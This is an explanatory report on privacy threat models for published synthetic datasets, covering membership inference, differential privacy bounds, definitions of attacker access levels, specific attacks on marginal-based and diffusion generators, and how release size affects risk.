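# Threat models for published synthetic datasets: access to the generator, fixed releases and attacker reference data

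## How synthetic data is published and what an attacker tries to learn

Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer draws from a statistical model of real ones. Hospitals, statistics offices and banks publish them in place of the real records so that outsiders can study the patterns without reading anyone's file. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little proposed the idea in 1993, building on their methods for filling gaps in incomplete data (Chapelle and Falissard, 2023, *Statistical properties and privacy guarantees of an original distance-based fully synthetic data*). Synthetic datasets for health research now include versions of COVID-19 patient records from the United States, cancer data from England, claims and hospital data from France, and birth registrations from Israel (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025, *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic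 data*).

The rows in such a file depend on real people's records, because the model learned from them, even though no row belongs to a real person. An outsider with the right knowledge can therefore sometimes work back from the file to a person. How often this succeeds depends on the outsider. A threat model explicitly describes that outsider: what they already know, what they can do with the system that made the data, and what they want to find out.

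Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, each a row with age, sex, district, diagnosis, length of stay and total charges. The hospital fits a model, called the generator, to these training data, then draws 1,000 artificial rows from it and posts them online as one file. The number of training records is n and the number of synthetic records is m; here both are 1,000. The file is a static release because the hospital never releases the generator and outsiders cannot request more rows.

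Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, built their privacy tests around this arrangement, reasoning that data holders who share tables mostly want to publish a single synthetic copy. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, report that it was also the usual commercial workflow between 2018 and 2022. Vendors have since moved towards letting customers work with the model itself.

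### Fitting and sampling

A generator typically works in two steps. It first fits the model's parameters to the training data, then samples artificial records one at a time from the probability distribution that those parameters define.

The simplest version only counts how often each value occurs. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST, shows this with coffee sales. For the hospital, if 240 of the 1,000 patients came in with heart failure, the model stores 24% for that diagnosis, and each artificial patient has a 24% chance of getting it. Treating every column separately loses the links between columns, so an artificial newborn may have dementia. Practical generators therefore model columns together.

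Nowok, Raab and Dibben wrote the widely used R package synthpop for confidential British census studies (*synthpop*, 2016). The package builds the artificial table column by column. By default, it fills the first column by drawing from the real values with replacement. For each later column, it fits a decision tree that splits the real patients into small groups (leaves) according to the columns already done. It then uses those splits to find each artificial patient's leaf and copies the value of a real patient in that leaf. Chapelle and Falissard, who use the same package, note that a complete artificial row is very unlikely to match a real one. Larger leaves make a match even less likely, but they blur the patterns that researchers want.

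So a single value in the file can be real even when no whole row is. Suppose the hospital synthesises age first, and exactly one of its patients is 97. Each artificial row then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving her age, and over 1,000 rows the chance that "97" appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If she were not in the training data, the chance would be zero. The hospital could prevent this particular disclosure by recoding all high ages as "90 and over" before fitting any model, and Chapelle and Falissard describe such manual cleaning as the first step of their procedure.

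A record can also leave a trace when none of its values are copied. If the same patient stayed 212 days while the average patient stayed five, her record alone raises the average stay in the training data by about 0.2 days, and a generator that reproduces averages will carry that increase into the synthetic data. Flexible models such as neural networks can also overfit, meaning that they learn peculiarities of individual training records. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that checks for copied rows miss this kind of dependence, and that it most affects people with rare combinations of values, since a common record resembles many others.

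### Three things an attacker may want

**Membership inference** means deciding whether a particular person's record (the target record) was in the training data. If the hospital built its file only from patients of an HIV clinic, knowing that a neighbour is in the training data means knowing that the neighbour has HIV. Pilgram and colleagues qualify this common example by noting that the attacker learns something only if the neighbour could have been someone without HIV. An attacker who picks targets from a list of HIV patients already knows the diagnosis.

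**Attribute inference** means guessing a hidden value of a person whose other values are known. An employer who knows an employee's age, sex, district and dates of absence might guess the diagnosis and act on it. Such a guess can be accurate because of ordinary statistics rather than a leak. If most patients over 90 from one district have dementia, a good synthetic file will show it, and the attacker can then make a decent guess about anyone over 90 there, including people who were never patients at the hospital. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much better the guesses are for people in the training data than for people outside it.

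**Reconstruction** means recovering whole training records, or even the whole training set. The attacker would then have the patient file itself, which publishing artificial records was meant to prevent. Usage varies, and *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) applies the word to filling in all the hidden values of a person whose other values the attacker knows. This report calls that attribute inference on several columns at once.

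### The membership game

Researchers measure membership inference by repeating a game between a data holder and an attacker many times. Stadler and colleagues use the following version for synthetic data, shown here with the hospital's numbers.

1. The attacker chooses a target record and hands it to the data holder.
2. The data holder draws 999 other records at random from the population and flips a fair coin in secret.
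3. On heads, the data holder adds the target as record 1,000. On tails, a random other person's record takes that place, so that the size of the training set gives nothing away.
4. The data holder fits a generator on the 1,000 records and publishes 1,000 synthetic ones.
5. The attacker studies the file, together with whatever else the threat model allows, and guesses how the coin fell.

Two rates describe the outcome. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "in" guesses among the rounds where the target was in the training data. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of "in" guesses among the rounds where it was not. The attacker's advantage is the difference:

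advantage = TPR − FPR

With a fair coin, this measure equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses blindly and 1 for one who is always right. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for attacks on trained models.

Suppose the 97-year-old is one of ten people that age in a population of 100,000, and the attacker says "in" whenever the age 97 appears in the file. When she is in the training data, that age appears in about 65% of rounds. When she is not, it still appears in about 6%, because one of the other nine may be in the training data by chance. The advantage is about 0.6, and the attacker guesses the coin flip correctly about 80% of the time.

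The same attacker would learn almost nothing about a 60-year-old with a common diagnosis, so the choice of target matters. Yeom and colleagues draw a new target in every round and measure an average over people, whereas Stadler and colleagues keep one target fixed and redraw the rest of the training data, which gives a separate figure for each person.

Many attacks produce a score instead of a yes or no, such as how close the nearest synthetic row is to the target. The attacker then guesses that the target was in the training data if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true members but also raises more false alarms. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random round with the target in the training data gets a higher score than a random round without it, counting a tie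 as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

None of these figures means much without the base rate, which is the best success rate an attacker could have without seeing the release. The base rate is 50% in the game because the coin is fair, but it is rarely 50% in practice. For example, the hospital's 1,000 patients are 1% of the population, so an attacker who answers "not in" for everybody is right 99% of the time without opening the file.

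The fair coin can also make a single "in" guess look more certain than it is. If the attacker from the example finds a 97 in the published file, any of ten people could be its source, and the probability that the woman was a patient rises from 1% to about 10%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) criticises advantage for this reason and proposes reporting the share of "in" guesses that are correct, given how common membership really is. Advantage is still useful for measuring how strongly the published file depends on one person's record, but it does not measure how sure a real attacker would be that a person was a patient.

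### Differential privacy

Playing the game tests one attacker at a time. Differential privacy instead puts a limit on all of them. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Replacing someone else's record in the training data with a patient's can multiply the probability of any outcome the patient fears by at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an outcome with a 10% chance rises to 11% at most. For ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and for ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Many practical methods use a slightly weaker form, which adds a very small constant δ to the upper bound on the probability. Some definitions add or remove a record instead of swapping one. Under those, a swap counts as two changes, so the factor can be as large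 as e^(2ε).

The formula limits the membership game because the attacker's guess of "in" counts as an outcome. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1. This bound is 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but above about ε = 0.7 it exceeds 1 and no longer rules out any advantage. Applying the definition to both "in" and "out" guesses gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is 0.9999, so the guarantee alone does not rule out an almost perfect attack. These limits hold even if the attacker knows every training record except the target.

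The synthpop default for the first column fails the definition of differential privacy for every ε. The 97-year-old's age has a 63% chance of appearing if she is in the training data and no chance if she isn't, and no multiple of zero reaches 63%. A differentially private version would count the patients at each age, add random noise to the counts and draw ages in proportion to the noisy counts, so that "97" could appear whether or not she was a patient. The list of possible ages must then come from outside the training data. Stadler and colleagues found two implementations of private generators that read value ranges and categories from the training data, which broke the privacy guarantee of the designs.

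Noise usually enters during fitting, so the guarantee applies first to the generator's parameters. It extends to the published file because sampling never goes back to the training data. Once the parameters are fixed, the probability that sampling yields a file in S doesn't depend on which patients led to them. The overall probability of such a file is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely fitting is to produce each set of parameters. Swapping one patient changes each weight by a factor of at most e^ε, so the average also changes by at most that factor. The same argument covers anything else that someone does with the output, which is called post-processing. The hospital could therefore publish a hundred files from the same generator under the same ε. NIST points out that many generators come with no such guarantee.

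### Describing the attacker

The game does not specify what "whatever else the threat model allows" includes. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a software toolbox for attacking synthetic data, splits this into parts that a tester can vary independently.

The first part is a prior over the training data, meaning a probability for each dataset that the attacker thinks the hospital might have used. An attacker with a large collection of similar patient records (reference data) may treat the training data as a random sample from such a collection. At the other extreme, the attacker knows all but one of the 1,000 records. The toolbox separates beliefs about the target from beliefs about everyone else. For example, a neighbour who saw the ambulance might know nothing about the other patients but put the chance that the target was a patient at 80%, which is then the neighbour's base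 rate.

Threat models also differ in how much the attacker knows about the generator. The attacker may know nothing about it, be able to run the same fitting procedure on their own data, or have the trained parameters. Houssiau and colleagues also allow for an attacker who knows the procedure but is unsure of its settings.

The last part is the attacker's goal, expressed as a question with a definite answer for every possible training set: whether the target is in it, which value completes a partial record, or what all the records are.

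An attacker's prior knowledge and knowledge of the generator together determine whether they can practice the attack. Someone who can draw plausible training sets, half with the target's record and half without, can run the hospital's procedure on them to produce any number of practice files. They can then train a classifier to tell which files came from training sets that included the target. The generators fitted to these training sets are called shadow models. An insurer that has 10,000 patient records from the same region, and knows from the documentation that the hospital ran synthpop with default settings, could do this for any customer. A journalist who has only the published file and a politician's age, district and dates in hospital could not, and would have to look for the politician's diagnosis in the file's 1,000 rows.

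## What "black-box" means for a published dataset

The insurer that can practise on synthpop and the journalist who has only the file hold the same 1,000 synthetic rows, but they differ in what they know about the generator and what they can do with it. Researchers usually describe this difference with terms from attacks on trained models, such as "black-box" and "white-box". For a published dataset, "black-box" has at least three meanings, and an attack that works under one may be impossible under another.

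### Four levels of access

To fit its generator, the hospital runs an algorithm that turns the training data, some settings and a stream of random numbers into a set of parameters θ. Every attacker considered here has the published file. The levels differ in what the attacker has besides the file:

- **Release-only access:** nothing. The attacker does not know how the hospital made the file.
- **Algorithm access:** the attacker can run the same algorithm, with the same settings, on any records they choose. This gives them generators of their own, but they never touch the hospital's.
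- **Query access:** the attacker can draw as many further rows as they like from the hospital's generator.
- **Weight access:** the attacker holds θ itself.

Weight access includes query access, because anyone with the parameters can draw rows from them. Algorithm access and query access do not include each other. A customer of a data portal may draw a million rows without learning what method produced them, while someone who has downloaded synthpop cannot draw any rows from the hospital's generator. An attacker can learn the hospital's distribution precisely by drawing many rows, but running the algorithm shows how a distribution changes when one person's record is added to the training data, which is the change an attacker tries to detect in membership inference.

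Reference data are a separate matter. An attacker at any of these levels may have none or a great deal.

### One term, several attackers

In the TAPAS toolbox, Houssiau and colleagues use "black-box" for access to the algorithm. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an attacker who can draw unlimited records from the trained generator and is assumed to know the algorithm too. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the strictest black-box attacker has only the synthetic file and the target record. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker with only the synthetic file and "partial black-box" for one who also has reference data.

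A more specific label does not always make the attacker's access clear. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes its attack as "pure black-box", meaning that the attacker sends no queries to the generator, but the attacker knows the generator's architecture and trains copies of it, which requires algorithm access. Guépin and colleagues test a "Published" scenario in which the attacker has just one synthetic file, but also knows the publisher's algorithm and runs it on that file to make practice data.

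"No-box" is clearer, but papers don't all use it the same way. Houssiau and colleagues use it for an attacker with no information about the generator, as do Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Synth-MIA*, a software library of attacks. Ward and colleagues add "calibrated" when the attacker has reference data, and they call access to the algorithm "shadow-box". But Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, call their setting no-box even though the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings. "White-box" usually means access to the generator's weights, but Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, use it for an attacker who has the algorithm's full code.

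| Term | Source | What the attacker has besides the file | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Houssiau and colleagues | The algorithm, to run on any data | Algorithm |
| Black-box | Guépin and colleagues | Unlimited draws from the trained generator, and the algorithm | Query and algorithm |
| Black-box | Plasencia Palacios and colleagues | Unlimited synthetic datasets, and the algorithm without its code | Query and algorithm |
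| Black-box | van Breugel and colleagues | Nothing in the strictest case; reference data in their own attack | Release-only |
| Black-box | Zhumagambetov and colleagues | Nothing | Release-only |
| Partial black-box | Zhumagambetov and colleagues | Reference data | Release-only |
| Pure black-box | *MIA-EPT* | The generator's architecture | Algorithm |
| No-box | Houssiau and colleagues; Ward and colleagues | Nothing | Release-only |
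| No-box | Lautraite and colleagues | The algorithm and its settings | Algorithm |
| Calibrated no-box | Ward and colleagues | Reference data | Release-only |
| Shadow-box | Ward and colleagues | The algorithm | Algorithm |
| Uncertain-box | Houssiau and colleagues | The algorithm, but not its exact settings | Algorithm, in part |
| White-box | Houssiau and colleagues | The algorithm and the trained parameters | Weight |
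| White-box | Plasencia Palacios and colleagues | The algorithm's full code | Algorithm |

Readers can usually tell which level of access one of these terms refers to by checking whether the attacker trains copies of the publisher's generator. An attacker who does has algorithm access, whatever term the paper uses.

### Hard cases

Suppose the hospital posts its file with a note reading "generated with synthpop". The package is free and open source, so anyone can run it on their own records, and the note alone gives the public algorithm access. The definition used by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues would count this as white-box, although nobody outside the hospital has seen the fitted decision trees. But the note does not give the order in which the hospital synthesised the columns or the minimum size of a leaf. Houssiau and colleagues call this situation uncertain-box. The attacker assigns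 a probability to each plausible setting and draws a new setting for every practice run, to train the attack to work with all of them.

If the hospital used a vendor's closed commercial software, an attacker who buys a licence can run the algorithm but not read it. The attacker can then carry out an attack that only compares practice files, but not one that exploits the algorithm's inner steps, like the ones described below.

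Now suppose the hospital runs a portal where registered users can request more rows. This is query access. Guépin and colleagues plausibly suggest offering it because some users want to train a model on more records than the original data contained. Van Breugel and colleagues consider unlimited generation unrealistic, because a publisher either offers no such service or charges for it. A portal that caps each user at 5,000 rows is closer to a larger static release.

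If the portal fits a new generator for each request, users receive output from many generators instead of more output from one. Each new fit also uses the training data again, which weakens the privacy guarantee. If each fit is differentially private with ε = 1, the basic rule of adding up privacy losses gives ten fits a combined guarantee of ε = 10.

The label is most misleading in *Neighborhood Watch*. Lautraite and colleagues attack three methods that build each synthetic record by mixing similar real records. The simplest, SMOTE, picks a real record and one of its nearest neighbours and places the synthetic record at a random point on the line between them. The attacker runs the publisher's method on 50 practice datasets and trains a classifier on the results, which requires algorithm access. In their list of contributions, Lautraite and colleagues also call this attack black-box, which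 they later define as query access, but the attacker doesn't have query access either. Comparing these results with the no-box results of Ward and colleagues would mean comparing two different attackers.

### What knowing the algorithm adds

Attacks on marginal-based generators show what an attacker can do with this knowledge. A marginal is a table of how often values occur together. For example, a two-way marginal could give the share of patients in each combination of age band and diagnosis. A marginal-based generator measures some of these tables in the training data, adds noise for differential privacy, and draws rows that match the noisy tables.

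One such generator, MST, measures every column separately and then just enough pairs of columns to link them all in a tree. The hospital's six columns form 15 possible pairs, and MST would measure five of them. It favours strongly related pairs but chooses with some randomness. A patient's record affects the published file mainly through these measurements, so an attacker does better by concentrating on the five measured pairs.

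Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, built an attack called MAMA-MIA on this idea:

1. The attacker draws a random sample from the reference data and runs the algorithm just until it has chosen its pairs. The attacker repeats this 50 times and counts how often the algorithm chooses each pair.
2. For each chosen pair, the attacker finds the share of synthetic rows with the target's two values and divides it by the share of reference records with those values.
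3. The attacker adds up the ratios, weighting each by its count from step 1. A high total suggests that the target was in the training data.

Written as a formula, with w for the count of a pair F and F(t) for the target's values in that pair,

score(t) = Σ w(F) · P_synthetic(F(t)) / P_reference(F(t))

Suppose the algorithm chose the pair age band and diagnosis in 48 of the 50 runs. If 0.6% of the synthetic patients share the target's age band and diagnosis, against 0.4% of the reference patients, the ratio is 1.5 and the pair adds 48 × 1.5 = 72 to the score.

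DOMIAS, the attack by van Breugel and colleagues, also divides a density in the synthetic data by a density in the reference data. It estimates both with general-purpose methods because it assumes nothing about the algorithm. Golob and colleagues compared DOMIAS with MAMA-MIA on US demographic data with 15 columns. They trained three differentially private generators on 1,000 records and repeated most attacks 30 times. DOMIAS did not do significantly better than guessing. At ε = 10, MAMA-MIA reached an AUC of 0.61 against MST, 0.58 against PrivBayes and 0.61 against Private-GSD. Both attacks used the same reference data, which included the training records without labels, so the gap comes from tailoring MAMA-MIA to the generator's algorithm. An attack with an AUC of 0.61 is still weak against most targets.

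The same experiments compare an attacker who can read the algorithm with one who can only run it. The strongest TAPAS attack runs the full generator many times and learns only from its output. With 4,000 practice files, it reached 0.60, 0.57 and 0.50 against the same three generators. Scores varied by about 0.1 between trials, so MAMA-MIA was clearly more accurate only against Private-GSD. It was far faster against all three, taking 14 minutes instead of 1.8 days against MST and six minutes instead of almost nine days against Private-GSD.

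Andrey, Le Bars and Tommasi (2025), in *TAMIS*, found that the attacker does not need the practice runs. In a tree like MST's, two columns without a direct link are related only through the columns between them, so their relationship in the synthetic data is usually weaker. The attacker can therefore measure the relationship between every pair of columns in the published file and keep the tree with the strongest links. In tests on files from 50 training sets at five values of ε, this method recovered MST's exact tree every time, without using the algorithm's settings or the size of the training data.

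They then used the tree to attack whole households, which are easier targets than individuals because their members have similar records. At ε = 10 the AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.69 for MAMA-MIA, and at ε = 1,000 it was 0.78 compared with 0.75. At ε = 1 and below, no attack had significant success. The improvement over MAMA-MIA is small, but the attacker needs to know much less.

The recovered structure was almost never fully correct for PrivBayes, where a column can depend on several others at once. At high ε, about half of the recovered dependencies were right. To measure how much these errors weakened the attack, Andrey and colleagues gave one version of it the true structure. At ε = 100, this raised its AUC against individuals from 0.64 to 0.67. At ε = 10, the AUC hardly changed, because the added noise had already hidden most of what the structure could expose.

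### White-box and black-box tracks in the MIDST competition

The MIDST competition included both weight access and algorithm access. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, ran it for the 2025 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The targets were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from noisy copies of the training records and then turn pure noise into new records. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, report over 700 submissions from 71 participants.

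The organisers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Entrants got 30 practice models with their complete training sets. They then had to identify the training records of 20 further models from a list of candidates, exactly half of which were members. Entrants had the models' parameters and synthetic output in the white-box tracks, and the synthetic output but not the models in the black-box tracks. Two tracks used a single table, and two used several linked tables from the same bank. The score was the share of members that an attack identified while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members, so guessing would score 10%.

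| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, several tables | 35% | None clearly better than guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, several tables | 23% | 20% |

If there were equal numbers of members and non-members, about 82% of the records that the winning single-table attack identified as members would be members when the attacker had the generator's parameters, and about 71% when the attacker did not. Withholding the parameters therefore weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it.

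*Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team won all four tracks. When the team had the model's parameters, it added noise to a candidate record and measured the model's error in removing that noise, which tends to be lower for records in the training data. It repeated this with 300 noise patterns at seven noise levels and trained a small neural network on the resulting 2,100 errors for each record. Without the parameters, the team fitted its own diffusion model to the published synthetic rows, using the organisers' configuration, and measured that model's errors instead.

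The scores depend on the attacker's skill as well as access. Wu and colleagues' attack had full parameters, but with only one noise pattern it caught about 25% of members, no more than the best black-box entry. SecMI, a well-known attack on image models, did little better than guessing. The scores are therefore lower limits on what each level of access allows. They also don't measure what an attacker could do with release-only access, because the black-box entrants knew the algorithm and had 30 labelled training sets from the same bank.

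### Should a test assume that the attacker knows the algorithm?

Most of these researchers agree that a publisher who posts only a file can keep the generator's parameters private and refuse queries. They disagree about whether to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Golob and colleagues do, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. Houssiau and colleagues call the assumption "consistent with good security practices". Ward and colleagues argue that privacy tests should focus on attackers who know nothing about the generator.

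Their main argument is that publishers can defeat algorithm-based attacks by withholding the details of the algorithm. Publishers cannot withhold reference data in the same way because, as van Breugel and colleagues point out, nobody can stop an attacker from acquiring similar records elsewhere. On this view, a test should grant the attacker only what the publisher cannot control. The other side can reply that a publisher cannot keep a method's name secret for long. The parameters can stay on one server, but the staff, the software vendor and perhaps an ethics committee know which method the hospital used. One of them could mention it five years later, when the hospital can no longer recall the published file.

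Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, writes that an organisation following responsible practice will not disclose its architecture or code. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, also consider disclosure unlikely. Actual releases give reason to doubt this. Lautraite and colleagues cite two multiple sclerosis studies that released synthetic patient data and reported both the method, Avatar, and its main privacy setting. Chapelle and Falissard named synthpop in their paper on French hospital data. Researchers have good reason to publish such details, because readers need them to judge which analyses the synthetic data can support. A test of these files would have to assume algorithm access, even if, as Ward could argue, the publishers should have said less.

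Secrecy also fails if an attacker can work out the method from the file, though the evidence on this is mixed. Andrey and colleagues can recover the tree without the settings, and they note that an attacker could run the whole attack without knowing which method the publisher used. When they tried the MST attack on PrivBayes files, its yes-or-no guesses were at least as accurate as those of MAMA-MIA's PrivBayes version, except at ε = 1,000. Using the PrivBayes attack on MST files worked badly, and they leave a proper test of an attacker who doesn't know the method to future work. Golob and colleagues suggest that a publisher could defend MST by choosing the measured pairs by hand, because an attacker could not predict them from practice runs. That should help less against an attacker who reads the pairs off the published file.

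Computing time is a better argument for Ward and colleagues' position. Shadow-model attacks may require training many new generators for each target, and a large modern generator can take hours to train. In one experiment by Golob and colleagues, making the practice files for a single TAPAS attack on Private-GSD took 387 days of processor time. Release-only attacks need much less computation and work on the output of any generator, so a tester can compare many generators in the same way. But MAMA-MIA and TAMIS show that an algorithm-based attack can also need little computation once somebody has studied the algorithm, at least for marginal-based generators.

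Disclosure makes attacks stronger. Ward and colleagues cite evidence of this even for differentially private generators and conclude that publishers should disclose as little as possible. But if naming the method would make a file noticeably less safe, a good result in a release-only test depends on the method staying secret. A differential privacy guarantee does not depend on secrecy, because its limit on attacks already allows for an attacker who knows the algorithm.

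Withholding the method is a sensible extra precaution, but a test that relies on it is valid only while the method stays secret. The uncertain-box setting can partly account for this secrecy. A tester can treat the choice of generator as another unknown, practise on several common generators, and report the result next to the one for an attacker who knows the algorithm.

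## What a fixed number of published records hides

The hospital's 1,000 published rows are a sample from its generator, so their patterns are partly due to chance. If 0.3% of the rows show a certain diagnosis, the generator's actual rate could easily be 0.2% or 0.5%. One patient's record may change that rate by only 0.1 percentage points. An attacker who can query the generator can reduce the uncertainty by drawing more rows, but an attacker who has only the fixed release cannot.

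### Telling two generators apart

Take an attacker who knows the other 999 training records and an algorithm that involves no randomness in fitting. Only two generators are then possible: one fitted with the target's record and one fitted with a known replacement. The attacker has m rows from one of them and must decide which. The best possible advantage, A(m), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two generators give to any set S of possible files:

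A(m) = max over S of ( P[file in S | target in] − P[file in S | target out] )

Statisticians call this gap the total variation distance. It cannot shrink as m grows, because an attacker with 1,001 rows can ignore one of them and do as well as with 1,000. It is also at most m times the advantage from one row, A(m) ≤ m · A(1), so if one row gives an advantage of 0.001, 100 rows give at most 0.1. With unlimited rows, however, the attacker can measure every frequency as precisely as they like, so A(m) approaches 1 if the two generators differ at all.

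Most attackers don't know the other 999 records, and many algorithms add noise or start from random values. Training with the target record could therefore produce many different generators, some of which could also arise without it. Even an attacker who has learned the generator's distribution exactly may be unable to tell whether the target was in the training data. This limits the attacker's advantage, however large m becomes, and the limit is no higher than the advantage the attacker could achieve with the generator's parameters.

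The attacker's advantage against the 97-year-old patient from the first section has such a cap. An attacker who looks for her age in 1,000 synthetic rows has an advantage of about 0.6. With unlimited rows, the attacker would know for certain whether anyone aged 97 is in the training data, but the advantage would rise only to 0.91, because in about 9% of the rounds without her, at least one of the nine other people her age is in the training data.

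*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) gives an upper bound on the success of attacks averaged over many people. It covers generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a neural network learns to produce records that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The target is either a random training record or a random member of the population, and the attacker can draw unlimited rows from the generator. The attacker's advantage is at most r, the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the population's, and the AUC is at most 1/2 + r − r²/2. For r = 0.2, the AUC cannot exceed 0.68.

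For GANs, this cap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training records, if the network is flexible enough and training goes well. Halving the cap takes 16 times as many records. The result rests on an assumption about how training selects the parameters, which Lin and colleagues consider unlikely to hold strictly in practice. Because the cap is an average, a few unusual people can face a high risk even when it is low.

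### A rare category

Suppose the target is the only one of the hospital's 1,000 patients with a rare enzyme disorder, and the generator reproduces the frequencies of diagnoses exactly. As with the 97-year-old's age, the chance that the disorder appears at least once in m rows is 1 − 0.999^m. This is 9.5% for 100 rows, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. If the attacker knows that nobody else in the training data has the disorder, it can appear only if the target's record is in that data, so these percentages are also the attacker's advantage.

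Now suppose one other patient in the training data has the same disorder. Its frequency is 2 in 1,000 with the target and 1 in 1,000 without, so a file of 1,000 rows contains an average of two cases or one, respectively. The actual count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.4 around the higher average and 1.0 around the lower, so the averages differ by only about one standard deviation. The probability of exactly two cases is 27% with the target and 18% without, so finding two cases is weak evidence that the target was in the training data. The attacker does best by guessing "in" whenever the file has two or more cases. That happens in 59% of rounds with the target and 26% of rounds without, for an advantage of 0.33.

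| Rows published | Best advantage, target is the only case | Average number of cases if one other patient has the disorder (target in / out) | Best advantage in that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 2 / 1 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 10 / 5 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | over 0.99 | 40 / 20 | 0.94 |

The gap between the averages grows in proportion to m, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of m, so four times as many rows make the gap twice as large in standard deviations. If 100 other patients shared the target's diagnosis, the gap would be a tenth of a standard deviation at 1,000 rows, and the attacker would need about 100,000 rows for it to reach one standard deviation. A small release therefore hides ordinary patients much better than unusual ones.

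Publishing fewer rows makes researchers' estimates less precise, because they face the same sampling error as the attacker. An estimate that 24% of patients have heart failure has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 rows and 4.3 points with 100. The smaller file would cut the attacker's advantage against the only patient with the disorder from 0.63 to 0.10, but it would be too imprecise for many studies.

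### Experiments that vary the number of rows

Van Breugel and colleagues trained TVAE, a neural-network generator for tables, on 500 records from a California housing dataset and varied the number of synthetic rows the attacker received. Attacks became more successful as the number of rows grew, whether or not they used reference data, because the attacker could estimate the generator's distribution more accurately. When they repeated the experiment on heart-failure records, the results were noisier but showed the same trend. They advise publishers to consider carefully how much synthetic data to release.

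Guépin and colleagues let an attacker draw between 5,000 and 100,000 rows from a generator trained on 1,000 census records, and the attack's accuracy hardly changed with the number of rows. But the attacker used the extra rows only to build practice training sets, and still examined a random 1,000 rows to decide whether the target was in the real training data. The experiment therefore shows that 5,000 rows are enough to practise on, but does not show how much an attacker could learn by examining all 100,000. They suggest that combining the predictions from many subsets of 1,000 might improve the attack. They also expect releases smaller than the training data to weaken it, but did not test this.

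A third experiment used counterfactuals, which explain a model's decision by showing a similar person who would have received a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be shown their own record with a higher income. Babaei, Wang and colleagues collected many such records and attacked them as if they were a synthetic dataset (*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, 2026). They report that attacks needed 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals to work best on their two smaller datasets, and 5,000 to 10,000 on the two larger ones.

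The published figures for one of the larger datasets, on American incomes, show little effect from adding counterfactuals. The AUC stayed between 0.502 and 0.506 as their number rose from 500 to 10,000. Each run tested 500 members and 500 non-members, so chance alone can easily move even a five-run average by 0.01. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack caught 1.1% of members with 500 counterfactuals and 1.6% with 1,000, and the share then stayed level.

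These results are compatible because extra rows help only if the generator retains information about the target and the attack uses the rows to look for it. The housing generator was trained for 2,000 passes over 500 records, which encourages overfitting, so it retained a lot that an attack could find. The income model had about 120,000 training records, each of which probably had very little influence on it. If the cap is close to zero, an attack will stay near chance at any m.

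The rule that more rows cannot hurt the attacker also applies only to the best possible attack. An attack that measures the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic row may gain little from a larger file, since with enough rows one will be close to almost anyone. Finding that one attack does no better with more rows is therefore poor evidence that a publisher can safely release more. The housing experiment and the rare-disorder calculation are better guides for a publisher whose generator may overfit or whose data include unusual people.

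### Does withholding the generator strengthen the guarantee?

The ε of a differentially private generator covers both its parameters and the published file. A hospital that publishes only synthetic records reveals less, so a smaller ε might hold for that release. Researchers call this improvement privacy amplification.

Lin and colleagues proved that, even without deliberate noise in training, m rows from a GAN trained on n records satisfy differential privacy under some assumptions, with a δ proportional to m/n. This δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, so it needs to be far below 1/n. Publishing m real records chosen at random from the n also has a δ of m/n, since each patient has that chance of full exposure. For the hospital, m = n, so the result guarantees nothing. Lin and colleagues conclude that publishers still need differentially private training.

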